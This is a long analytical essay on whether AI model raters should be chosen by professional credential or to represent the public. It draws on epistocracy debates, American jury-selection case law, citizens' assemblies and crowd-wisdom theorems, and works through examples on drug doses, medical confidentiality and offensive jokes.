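Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five kinds of misleading wording on moral philosophers and lay people. The overall effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a strict test, wording swayed the philosophers in one scenario and the lay people in two, though one of the lay people's two results would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

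Philosophers may still have something to teach a model despite these results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared them with people who were nearly as educated, and the puzzles tested verdicts on extreme cases, while much of a philosopher's skill lies in judging arguments. A developer would probably learn more from an ethicist's reasons than from her ratings. But the results do undermine the idea that a doctorate makes someone's verdict on a hard case reliable. They also suggest that showing raters the prompts in random order would be an easy precaution.

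A credential that reliably identifies knowledgeable people may still select an unrepresentative group of them. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing people by their observed competence will often produce a biased selection. (Epistocracy is rule by those who know more.) A licence check could correctly identify people who know housing law and still produce a pool in which almost nobody has ever faced eviction. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid this kind of objection, and that the objection to the others relies on questionable factual assumptions. A developer could check such assumptions for a rater pool by comparing the licensed raters with tenants.

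### "What makes you boss?"

Even if a credential identified experts perfectly, Estlund argues, it wouldn't follow that they should have more say. He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient about the operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Without consent, Estlund holds, power over people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Someone who thinks his own race should rule has no veto, because his view isn't reasonable. But even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine could not justify coercing them.

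In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to credentials. He argued that a decision is not binding on everyone just because college graduates or economists made it, since some reasonable citizens could doubt that those groups know best.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in a reply Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that badly informed people should not have power over others, who will suffer from their mistakes. He thinks this is enough, and that nobody has to earn power by being an expert.

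Brennan's point is strong for drug doses. If most lay raters approved a dangerous dose, their being representative would not help the user who took it. Estlund considers this kind of harm too. He writes elsewhere that if some people know what a society ought to do, that is a strong but not conclusive reason to give them the power to do it. He also argues that fairness is not enough, because a coin toss is perfectly fair and nobody would want to make laws that way. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people partly because trials tend to produce correct verdicts.

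On this view, a developer should look for a procedure that reasonable people could accept and that tends to give good answers. Having a licensed pharmacist check a dose easily meets both conditions. Having a panel of pharmacists decide how much risk other people should take may not be acceptable to reasonable people, since they can trust the pharmacists' knowledge of chemistry and still reject their attitude to risk.

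### Does a chatbot need a public mandate?

Estlund is writing about governments, which can put people in prison, whereas a chatbot mostly gives advice that a user can ignore. One of the main objections to giving the public more say over AI is based on this difference. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that broader participation would use a lot of resources, duplicate existing institutions and create moral oversights of its own. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that govern AI more democratic.

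Himmelreich's core argument, as Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, is that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification such as coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives. He thinks AI adds no new coercion to what courts and governments already do. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people cannot opt out of it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

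Steingrüber and Baum offer a more useful test, which is whether the user can go elsewhere. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket, provided the user can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. It could become coercive if everyone had to shop through that one assistant.

By this test, most chatbots do not currently coerce anyone, because users can choose between several companies. But the choice matters less if the companies' models share the same norms, and Mercor supplies professionals to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the same pool of doctors taught all three companies' models when to refer a patient, a user who switched models might get the same referral. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned, along with some combination of expert judgment and public input.

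Coyne argues that developers also have a stake in their reputation, and perhaps in their freedom of speech, which gives them a good case for choosing whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral. Leaving a decision with them also makes clear who is to blame. Their case is weaker when the harm would fall on someone else, as with advice on a drug dose. Coyne would give representatives of the public binding influence over how a model handles political controversy.

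Some users want a professional's standard of care, including the caution. A person who picks a medical chatbot because doctors trained it has given something like a patient's consent to that standard. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a headache hasn't, especially since developers seldom reveal who rated the answers. A general chatbot could let users choose, for example by offering to answer as a cautious doctor would.

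Public authority also has a practical weakness. Schuster and Kilov deny that collecting ratings is democratic, even if everyone takes part. Unlike voters in a referendum, who can debate a proposal and see how their votes decide it, raters judge one answer after another without debate and cannot know what general rule the model will learn from their ratings. Raters may also share a mistake. In a society that glorifies youth, for instance, most might wrongly approve of endangering old people to protect young ones.

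This is a serious problem for Coyne's idea of raters as a legislature. Steingrüber and Baum point to a way round it by separating the choice of rules from the technique that puts them into a model. Members of the public could debate and adopt a rule about when a health answer should include a warning, and raters could then apply it to thousands of answers. The raters would be extending the public's judgment instead of the company's. A medical degree would be useful again, for recognising the cases the rule covers.

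### A drug dose

Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate tasks and giving raters the role that suits each one. For example, a user with toothache who has been taking paracetamol all day might ask whether he can have two more tablets. Pharmacists and doctors should judge whether the answer gives the right daily limit and warns him that many cold remedies also contain the drug. In this task the raters provide evidence about facts, so a lay majority should not be able to outvote them. They can settle most disagreements by looking up the dose.

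Coyne classifies a question like this as one of factual accuracy, but answering it also requires deciding how much to intrude, such as whether the chatbot should first ask if the user is thinking of harming himself. Suppose that asking 10,000 such users would prevent one overdose and cause 500 to leave without reading the advice (both figures are invented). Clinicians should estimate those numbers and say what might happen to the 500. Whether the trade is worth making is a question about values, which a representative group of users, including people who have been suicidal, should answer using the clinicians' estimates. The developer might still set a stricter minimum, since it will have to answer for a death.

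### Whether to tell a patient's family

A doctor's patient carries a gene variant that greatly increases the risk of cancer, and he refuses to tell his sister. The doctor asks an AI model whether she should tell the sister herself. Geneticists should rate what the answer says about the sister's chance of carrying the variant and how much early screening would help her. Lawyers should rate what it says about confidentiality. The medical profession's expectations in such a case are also a matter of fact, and doctors are the best source on them. The doctor needs to know them because she could lose her licence for breaking the rules.

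None of this settles whether the patient's privacy should outweigh his sister's health. Schuster and Kilov describe an early system, MedEthEx, that relied on a medical ethicist to answer such questions. The ethicist scored each case on four duties, including respect for a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and then chose the right response. From these answers, the system learned a rule that reflected the ethicist's priorities and predicted what the ethicist would advise, but it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

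Steingrüber and Baum break such a decision into finding the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them into a verdict. Professionals can help a great deal in finding the reasons. For example, a doctor may point out that patients may refuse to be tested if they expect her to tell their relatives. Patients and relatives should have at least as much say as doctors in weighing the reasons, since they bear the consequences. If the raters remain divided after hearing the facts, they should reward an answer that explains both sides and leaves the decision to the doctor, within the law.

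The right answer also depends on who is asking. If the patient himself asked whether to tell his sister, the doctor's duty of confidentiality would not apply to him. A model trained on doctors' ratings might still stress his right to privacy, even though he wanted help deciding what he owed her.

### Whether a joke is offensive

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether a joke about the night cleaners would be offensive in an office party speech. The answer depends partly on facts. The joke may contain a word that people use as an insult, and cleaners are more likely to know that than someone with a doctorate in linguistics. The number of people who would take offence is also a fact, and Coyne would use a representative sample to find it.

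Suppose that 35% of graduates and 65% of other people find the joke offensive, and that 40% of the target population are graduates (again, invented figures). The true share is

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 65% = 53%

In a pool that admits only graduates, 35% of raters would call the joke offensive, however large the pool was. If the developer kept only the majority verdict, the model would learn that the joke is harmless, although most people find it offensive. Majority voting in a representative pool would teach the model that the joke is offensive, but not that almost half the population disagrees. So the developer should keep the percentage, and include enough cleaners to report a separate figure for them, because the joke is about them.

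The percentage does not determine what the chatbot should do. The chatbot could help with the speech, suggest a different joke or tell the manager how the cleaners are likely to react. For a party speech, the developer can reasonably make that choice as a matter of style. If the joke were about a religious minority and the chatbot refused to repeat it to anyone, the decision would be closer to the political controversies that Coyne would refer to the public. A degree would not entitle a rater to a larger vote in either case.

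## What do juries and citizens' assemblies show about who should sit?

For almost seventy years, New York's courts could try important cases before juries that officials had picked for their supposed ability. Critics raised much the same objections to these juries as apply to a rater pool filtered by credential. American law eventually moved towards drawing jurors at random from the whole community. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public develop policy advice, often go further and reserve places for people without degrees.

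### New York's "blue ribbon" juries

The U.S. Supreme Court described Manhattan's special juries in *Fay v. New York* (1947). From a general list of about 60,000 jurors, officials chose a special panel of about 3,000 after questioning each candidate under oath. The law excluded anyone who had a criminal conviction, whose objections to the death penalty would stop them from convicting, or who admitted that newspaper reports or a dislike of some law or defence would sway them. A judge could order a special jury from this panel if a case was important, complicated or unusually well publicised.

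None of these rules mentioned occupation, but the panel looked nothing like Manhattan's workforce:

| Occupation | Manhattan workforce, 1940 | Special panel, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and semi-professional | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Owners, managers and officials | 9.3% | 43% |
| Clerical and sales | 21.3% | 38% |
| Craftsmen and foremen | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Machine operatives | 17% | 0% |
| Service workers | 27.6% | 0% |
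| Labourers | 4.9% | 0% |

Executives, salesmen, engineers and stockbrokers filled many of the places on the special jury panel. Operatives, service workers and labourers made up almost half of the workforce but had nobody on it. Only about 30 of the jurors were women. The panel also had few doctors or lawyers, because New York exempted them from jury service.

A special jury convicted Fay and Bove, senior officials of two construction unions, of extortion for collecting more than $300,000 from contractors on a water project. They argued that the panel left out people who might understand a working man's point of view, and that special juries were readier to convict. A state council had found that special juries convicted in 83% of certain homicide cases in 1933 and 82% in 1934, compared with 43% and 37% for ordinary juries. But the two kinds of jury heard different cases, and prosecutors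 may have prepared the important ones better. Comparisons of expert and lay raters have the same weakness when the two groups judge different answers.

The Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Justice Jackson, for the majority, found no proof that the gap in convictions had lasted until 1945, by which time the state had improved its general list. The defendants also had not shown that officials excluded workers on purpose. Many workers might have failed the ordinary tests of citizenship, property and literacy, and nobody had compared the special panel with the general list. Jackson wrote that a defendant could demand a neutral jury but had "no constitutional right to friends on the jury".

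Justice Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that officials had turned away people who were fully qualified for ordinary juries. The officials claimed to select for intelligence, but they used a questionnaire that did not test it. Murphy accepted that the two men could hardly prove that the panel had harmed them, but he thought this should not matter, because the harm from excluding people is so subtle that it "escapes the ordinary methods of proof". If he was right, a developer should have to justify a credential filter when it adopts one, because the effect on the model may be just as hard to prove afterwards.

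In *People v. Blanchfield* (1965), a murder case in a New York trial court, Judge Geller granted a special jury because precedent required it, but urged the state to abolish the special jury panel. The judge explained that the official criteria had little to do with who got onto it. A survey had found that a large majority of general jurors met the legal standards for the panel, yet officials chose only three or four in every hundred, and no written standard governed their choice. The panel had proportionally more business people, educated people and men than the general list. A vendor that requires a law degree and then accepts a few applicants after an interview could have the same problem, because the degree would explain little about who got in.

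Geller also doubted that difficult cases needed special jurors. Civil trials often raised more complicated questions than murder trials, yet only six reported civil cases between 1901 and 1960 had used a special jury. New York abolished special juries in July 1965, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Abolishes Elite “Blue Ribbon” Juries*.

### The key men

Many federal courts got similar juries less formally. Court clerks asked prominent local citizens, known as "key men", to suggest jurors (Imlay, 1973, *Federal Jury Reformation*). A model letter from 1960 told them to look for people with good character, sound judgment and "fair education". Edwin Mills, a Johns Hopkins professor, studied the system and found that key men tended to favour certain occupations. According to *Time*, judges liked the key men's lists because they produced educated juries, but the lists left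 out blue-collar workers and Black Southerners.

Some courts also took volunteers. In Peoria, Illinois, 29% of the volunteers were housewives, 23% were unemployed and 16% were retired. They presumably had time to spare, and the same may be true of many professionals who sign up to rate AI answers.

The U.S. *Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968* replaced the key men with a lottery, requiring courts to draw names at random, normally from voter lists. A juror had to be an adult citizen who had lived in the district for a year, could speak English and read it well enough to fill in a form, was fit to serve, and had no serious criminal charge or conviction. Courts could not exclude anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin or economic status, but education is not on that list. People who ignored a summons without good excuse risked a $100 fine or three days in jail, which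 gave courts a remedy for self-selection that developers lack.

Random selection still reproduced any bias in the list of names. *Jury Selection as a Biased Social Process* examined a federal plan from 1970 and found a "Middle American" bias. Poorly educated and highly educated people had less than a fair chance of reaching the final lists, as did Black people, women, the young and the old.

### A representative pool, not a representative jury

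Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had asked in writing to serve. Women made up 53% of the people eligible in one district, but when its largest parish drew 1,800 names over about a year, only 12 were women's. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this system violated a defendant's right to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community.

The Court's reasoning is almost the opposite of the case for professional raters. It held that a jury protects defendants from overzealous prosecutors by applying the community's common sense, which the Court preferred to a judge's professional and "perhaps overconditioned or biased" reaction. On this view, jurors are useful partly because they are not professionals, though the Court allowed states to exempt people in occupations the community could not spare.

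Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that nobody had shown the trial was unfair and that the majority's talk of a "flavor" that a jury loses without women "smacks more of mysticism than of law". He added that doctors and lawyers presumably bring distinct qualities to a jury too, yet the majority was willing to exempt them. This objection is fair, because if a pool should contain every important perspective, a pool without professionals is incomplete too.

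The rule applies to the pool from which a court draws its jurors, and the jury that finally sits need not mirror the community. It could hardly be otherwise. If a group makes up 5% of a large pool, the chance that a random jury of 12 includes none of its members is

0.95¹² = 54%

Likewise, three raters who judge one answer cannot represent the public, but a pool of raters can over thousands of answers if the developer assigns the work at random.

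Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) turned the principle into a test. A defendant must show that:

1. the missing group is "distinctive" in the community;
2. its share of the jury pool is not fair and reasonable, given its share of the community;
3. the selection process itself causes the shortfall.

The state can then defend its process by showing that it serves a significant interest. Missouri let women opt out when they received a questionnaire and again when they received a summons, and it treated women who did not turn up as having opted out. Women were 54% of adults in the county, 26.7% of the people summoned and 14.5% of those who came. The Court found that Missouri's process failed the test.

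The defendant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, as the Civil Jury Project notes in its overview of the law. Courts measure the shortfall in two main ways:

absolute disparity = share of community − share of pool

comparative disparity = absolute disparity / share of community

Courts have no fixed threshold. Georgia's highest court has treated an absolute disparity above 10 percentage points as probably unconstitutional, and courts that use the comparative measure tend to look for 50% or more.

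### Does education make a group distinctive?

After a Maine jury convicted her of manslaughter, Linda Anaya argued that her county's jury pools contained too few young adults, blue-collar workers and people without a high school education. The table compares the last two groups with the women in Missouri, using figures from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's decision in *Anaya v. Hansen* (1986).

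| Group | Share of community | Share of pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Missouri | 54% | 14.5% | 39.5 points | 73% |
| Less than high school, Maine | 35.9% | 11.4% | 24.5 points | 68% |
| Blue-collar workers, Maine | 41.9% | 25.1% | 16.8 points | 40% |

The education gap looks large enough to support Anaya's claim, though part of it may come from old data. Her expert compared jurors from the early 1980s with the 1970 census, and schooling had probably risen in between. The court rejected her claim because it held that people with little schooling are not a distinctive group, not because of the numbers. Nearly every earlier court had agreed. The main exception was one of the court's own decisions, which it overruled.

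The court gave most of its reasons while discussing blue-collar workers. It considered the label vague because it covers both a ditch digger on the minimum wage and an oil rigger earning $150,000 a year. It also thought the special protection belonged to groups with a history of discrimination, such as women and Black people. Otherwise, it reasoned, barbers and Red Sox fans could also demand their share of the jury pool. The first reason does not apply well to education, because whether someone finished high school is much clearer than whether a job is blue-collar. People with the same schooling can still disagree about most things, though.

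Courts treat deliberate exclusion differently. In *Thiel v. Southern Pacific Co.* (1946), court officials admitted that they kept everyone who worked for a daily wage off jury lists, and the Supreme Court forbade the practice. The First Circuit explained that when a state deliberately bars people, the exclusion itself makes them a group, and that a state may not bar blue-collar workers, or even chess players, without a very special reason.

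A credential filter resembles the exclusion in *Thiel* more than the imbalance in Maine, because the job listing states who may not apply. By analogy, a developer would have to justify the filter whether or not people without the credential think alike. That would be easy for checking drug doses. Agreement screening is closer to the Maine case, since any loss of less educated raters would be a side effect. Judge Bownes, who accepted the result in *Anaya* only because precedent bound him, could not see why it should matter whether a group is missing by design or because of a poor process.

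These rulings set a legal minimum in a setting where a successful challenge can overturn a conviction. A developer that finds a shortfall can recruit more people, so it has less excuse for ignoring the problem.

### When the jury changes

Neither the Supreme Court nor Anaya's lawyers could show how a different pool would have changed a verdict. The best evidence concerns race. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) ran mock trials with six-person juries. According to Diverse: Issues in Higher Education's *Racially Mixed Juries Deliberate More*, 14 of the 29 juries were all white, and the other 15 each had four white and two Black members. Sommers told Gardella in an interview that most participants had turned up for real jury duty in a Michigan county. The juries watched a video of a Black defendant's trial and then deliberated.

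The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. Part of the difference came from white jurors, who cited more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on a mixed jury. The two kinds of jury reached similar verdicts, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006). But the experiment had only 29 juries, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

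Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, did find an effect on verdicts. They used more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake. The courts drew a pool of about 30 people at random, as Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2014) explains, and excuses and lawyers' challenges then reduced it to six jurors and usually one alternate. Some pools had Black members and others had none, purely by luck. If 3% of the names on a list belonged to Black residents (an invented figure), about 40% of pools would have none:

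0.97³⁰ = 40%

Because chance decided whether a jury pool included any Black people, the trials with and without them should have been alike in other ways. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. This gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member. In the raw figures, juries from all-white pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants, while juries from the other pools convicted 71% and 73%. The change therefore affected both groups, lowering the conviction rate for Black defendants and raising it for white defendants.

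The effect was much larger than a comparison of seated jurors' races with their verdicts would suggest. A person in the pool can affect the verdict without sitting on the jury. For example, a lawyer who uses a challenge to remove her has one fewer to use on someone else. This supports the Supreme Court's focus on the pool.

Both studies concern race in criminal trials, and neither measures the effect of adding a juror with a professional credential or excluding everyone without a degree. They do show that a small change in the jury pool can change what jurors decide from the same evidence. Sommers's result also depends on jurors meeting one another, so a mixed pool would not make a rater who works alone prepare more carefully.

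### Judges and lay people on the same bench

In many countries, professional judges and lay people decide criminal cases together. One common kind of German court has one professional judge and two lay judges. Each has one vote, and a conviction takes two thirds of the votes, so the lay judges can outvote the professional.

In *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*, Casper and Zeisel (1972) found that lay judges rarely changed a verdict, though they had somewhat more influence on sentences. Much of this could be because the lay and professional judges agreed, since most cases that reach a court have a fairly clear answer. Some could be because lay judges deferred to the professional, who has read the file, knows the law and leads the discussion. The study also relied on the professional judges' own accounts of how much influence the lay judges had.

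Lay judges have more influence in some Swedish trials. District courts usually seat one professional judge with three lay judges, whom political parties nominate. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) used the random assignment of lay judges to cases in Gothenburg to study how their party affected verdicts. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were convicted substantially more often when a lay judge came from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. In cases with female victims, convictions rose when a lay judge came from the Left Party. Lay judges from both parties also moved their more centrist colleagues towards their own positions.

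Giving lay people a vote therefore doesn't determine how much influence they will have, or ensure that their influence is benign. Having raters work separately helps, because a lay rater who hasn't heard the doctor's opinion can't defer to it. If a developer had doctors and patients discuss a question and recorded only the agreed answer, it might record the doctors' opinion as the patients' too.

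### Drawing lots for an assembly

Organisers of citizens' assemblies cannot fine people for staying at home. They typically send out thousands of invitations, of which only a few per cent lead to a volunteer, and then select members from the volunteers. People with more education tend to accept more often. Suppose that 30% of the 10,000 people invited are graduates, and that 6% of graduates and 2% of other people accept (all invented figures). The volunteers would then include

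3,000 × 6% = 180 graduates

7,000 × 2% = 140 others

so graduates would make up 56% of them, and a simple lottery would produce an assembly in which they had a majority.

Organisers correct this with quotas. France's 150-member climate convention of 2019–2020 included educational qualifications, age, sex, occupation and place of residence among its selection criteria. Climate Assembly UK also used education. Although American courts refused to treat groups defined by education as distinctive, assembly organisers routinely count education because they know it affects who volunteers and can easily correct for it.

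Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection, and a careless procedure can make those chances more unequal than necessary. Suppose an assembly of two needs one graduate and one non-graduate, and one man and one woman. The volunteers are three graduate men, one graduate woman, one non-graduate man and one non-graduate woman. The assembly must be either the graduate woman and the non-graduate man, or one of the graduate men and the non-graduate woman. Tossing a coin between these two options would give each graduate man a chance of about 17%. Choosing the first option only a quarter of the time would raise the lowest chance to 25%.

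Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies*, solved this problem for real assemblies with hundreds of volunteers and many overlapping quotas. Their algorithm finds a lottery over the assemblies that meet the quotas. The lottery makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. An earlier method, tested on data from real assemblies, had left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

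No algorithm can select people who never volunteered. In the invented example, a quota would bring graduates back to 30%, but the non-graduates would still come from the 2% who said yes, and they may be unusually confident or interested in politics. Likewise, a developer that recruits through a vendor can set a quota for people without degrees, but it will get only those who look for rating work online.

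### Experts as witnesses

Citizens' assemblies use experts roughly as a court does, to give evidence and answer questions before the members vote. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 ordinary members and a judge as chair. When it considered abortion, it heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, but only the members voted on what to recommend. They favoured changing the constitution, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

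For the antidepressant question, a psychiatrist would explain withdrawal and the risks of restarting the drug, and a pharmacist might explain how to reduce a dose gradually. Patients could describe how long they had waited for an appointment. The members would then decide whether an answer should send the user to her prescriber first. This gives the members the expertise they lack without giving a profession's norms extra weight in the decision.

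Whoever chooses the witnesses still has considerable power. If every witness were a psychiatrist who favoured referral, the members might never hear the case against it. Courts let each side call and question experts, and organisers of citizens' assemblies often appoint advisers with opposing views to check the programme. A single fact sheet written by the doctors whose influence a developer wants to limit would have neither protection.

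Discussion can change opinions considerably, but the direction depends on who takes part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing policy in mixed groups, with briefing papers and experts to question. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats generally moved closer together.

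For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in groups of about six. The liberal groups came from Boulder and the conservative ones from Colorado Springs. After talking to like-minded people, members held more extreme views and differed less within their group. If the same happens among professionals, doctors who meet to settle difficult ratings could strengthen a norm they already share, and their higher agreement afterwards would look like better data.

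### Can a crowd beat the experts?

People sometimes defend assemblies and juries by arguing that large or varied groups find better answers. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are usually right and err independently, a majority of them becomes more reliable as the group grows.

Independence is a demanding assumption. Suppose that lay raters are each right 90% of the time on half of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the other half, where many have heard the same myth. On average, a rater is right

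(90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%

of the time. Someone who knew only the 65% might expect a majority of 1,000 raters to be almost infallible. In fact, the majority would be right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second. It would score about 50%, which is worse than one rater alone.

Professionals can share mistakes too. Lawyers who learned the same outdated rule will all miss the same error, and hiring more of them won't catch it. Adding people from other backgrounds makes the majority more accurate if they know enough to be right more often than not and their mistakes have different causes.

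*Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) makes a stronger claim for variety. In its computer model, each solver used a simple rule to search a circle of numbers for the highest value, then passed its best result to the next solver. Randomly chosen groups did better than groups of the best individual solvers, because the best tended to search in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved mathematically that this happens under certain conditions.

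Suppose an answer has ten faults. Three excellent reviewers who trained together each find the same six, while three weaker reviewers each find four but find eight between them. The weaker reviewers do better as a team because reviewers can pool what they find, and a fault is easy to recognise once someone points it out.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem is true only with a further assumption, and argued that even then it establishes very little. Its assumptions guarantee that somebody can improve on any answer short of the best. The proof compares a varied group, large enough to include all the solvers it needs, with a group of "best" solvers who are in effect copies of one another, so it is unsurprising that the varied group wins. Thompson also argued that the simulations showed the benefits of randomness in a search rather than of diversity.

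This criticism is convincing. Because doctors are not copies of one another, the theorem cannot show that a random rater pool would beat a pool of doctors on a medical question. The example with ten faults doesn't depend on the theorem, but it fits some kinds of rating better than others. People who write a rubric together can add criteria their colleagues missed, so a patient might improve a list written by three physicians. Raters who only vote between two answers combine their votes but don't share what they noticed.

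Like Condorcet's theorem, Hong and Page's argument assumes that the question has a right answer, so it offers little help in deciding how much risk a patient should accept.

### Choosing the jury for a model

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of a jury to machine learning in *Jury Learning*. They trained a system to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a comment, using the comment's text and the rater's past labels and background. To judge whether a comment is toxic, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws raters who fit that description from the dataset, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also show which jurors would dissent and how a different jury would have decided.

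In an evaluation, people with experience of moderating online discussions chose juries that were more diverse than the dataset, and these juries changed 14% of the system's decisions about comments. The make-up of a pool, which most developers leave to whoever signs up, therefore decides a substantial number of cases, though the result does not show that the new decisions were better.

The method could make the weight of a credential visible. In the earlier antidepressant example, professionals preferred the answer that refers the user to her prescriber 80% of the time, and lay raters 40% of the time. A jury with three professionals and nine lay people would on average give that answer

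3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.4 = 6 votes

out of 12, and a jury with six of each would give it 7.2. A developer would have to choose one of these juries openly, instead of inheriting the balance from a recruiter. It could also use different juries for different questions, with more pharmacists for doses and more tenants for advice on evictions.

A simulated juror's accuracy depends on the ratings it was trained on. In the study by Orlikowski and colleagues, background alone barely predicted the judgments of new raters, so a developer could not simulate a doctor just by telling the system that a rater has a medical degree. The developer would need many ratings from real doctors. Gordon and colleagues worked with labels for comments, and ratings of a chatbot's long answers would be harder to predict. The method also doesn't settle who should choose the jury, so a developer could try several until one gave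 the verdict it preferred.

### Where raters differ from jurors

Jurors hear the same evidence, argue about it and can change their minds before they vote, while AI raters usually judge alone and in minutes. Working alone keeps raters from deferring to a confident colleague, but it also means nobody corrects their misunderstandings. A developer that collects only their votes cannot tell a careful objection from a misreading.

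Jurors and raters are also paid for different reasons. When Time reported on the new system, the federal courts were raising jurors' fees from $10 to $20 a day to compensate them for performing a duty. Raters take part for the money, and a professional may earn more than $100 an hour. High rates attract doctors who would otherwise be too busy, but a pool that depends on pay will always overrepresent people who need the work or find it worth their time.

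Jurors also risk little by disagreeing. English judges lost the power to punish jurors for their verdicts in 1670, and American courts inherited that protection. A vendor, however, can stop offering work to a rater who often disagrees with the majority or with the client's answers. Raters may then start guessing what the client wants instead of reporting what they think, even in a perfectly representative pool.

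Like raters, juries rarely give reasons for their decisions. But a trial is normally public, so anyone can hear the evidence and the verdict, and a defendant can challenge how the court chose the jury pool. Citizens' assemblies usually publish their recommendations and the evidence they heard. Raters work under confidentiality agreements, and a user who asks a model about her medicine can't find out whose judgments shaped the answer.

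## What would a defensible standard for a rater pool require?

American jury law requires a justification when a group is sufficiently underrepresented in the jury pool, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer that applied the same rule to its raters would have to decide who should judge which questions, select each panel carefully, check whether the mix of raters changes the results, and publish what it did. Eight requirements follow from the evidence on raters. Each has drawbacks, and some face serious objections.

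### Matching raters to questions

The developer should begin by naming the target population for each type of judgment, because nobody can measure how skewed a pool is without knowing what it should match. For the tone of a general chatbot's answers, the population might be its adult users. Judgments about the correct dose of a drug have no target population, since the average user's opinion has no bearing on what the drug does. Naming the population takes research, because a company that knows its users' email addresses may not know their education. The developer must also choose whether the population is the people who use a model or the people it affects, a question that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) deliberately leave open in *Position*.

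A developer should name the groups whose results it will report separately, because a rater pool can pick a model that suits the population as a whole but suits some groups worse. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate answers from 21 language models, then simulated letting small samples of Americans pick one model for everybody. Compared with representative samples of 100 people, samples of 100 white people tended to pick models that suited the whole population better but non-white people worse.

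A developer who selects raters by credential needs evidence that professionals do the rating task better than lay raters. The developer can test this by planting errors in some answers, as in the proposed experiment on doctors' ratings, and giving the lay raters a short fact sheet, which costs less than hiring professionals. If lay raters with the fact sheet still miss errors that professionals catch, the credential filter is justified for that task.

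Lay raters might approve dangerous answers while a developer tests whether licensed raters are needed. Where a mistake could kill someone, the developer should therefore start with licensed raters and use the test to decide whether to drop the requirement. For judgments about tone or length, it should start without the requirement.

Factual and evaluative questions should go to separate panels. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary rater, Alice, to show the risk of combining them. Alice wants a chatbot to keep a user in a health crisis alive, so she picks the answer she thinks gives him the best chance, but she has no medical training and picks the wrong one. The data then record a preference for the more dangerous answer, the opposite of what she wanted. In Coyne's terms, she gave evidence about facts when she was better placed to speak for the public.

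Two panels cost more than one and take longer to organise. Dividing the work between them also requires separating questions of fact from questions of value, which often isn't possible. Choosing which side effects to mention, for instance, is partly a judgment about what matters to patients. A developer can send such questions to both panels, accept the answers they agree on, and look more closely at the rest.

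### Filling the panels

A panel of professionals should include several outlooks, so that one person's philosophy does not decide the result, as it could have in the study by Jafari and colleagues. A developer could have applicants rate a dozen difficult answers before hiring them, and recruit from hospitals, private practices and public clinics. Requiring varied outlooks makes scarce specialists even harder to find. It might also bring fringe views onto the panel alongside mainstream ones, so applicants should first pass a factual test that excludes, for example, a doctor who believes patients can safely stop any drug overnight.

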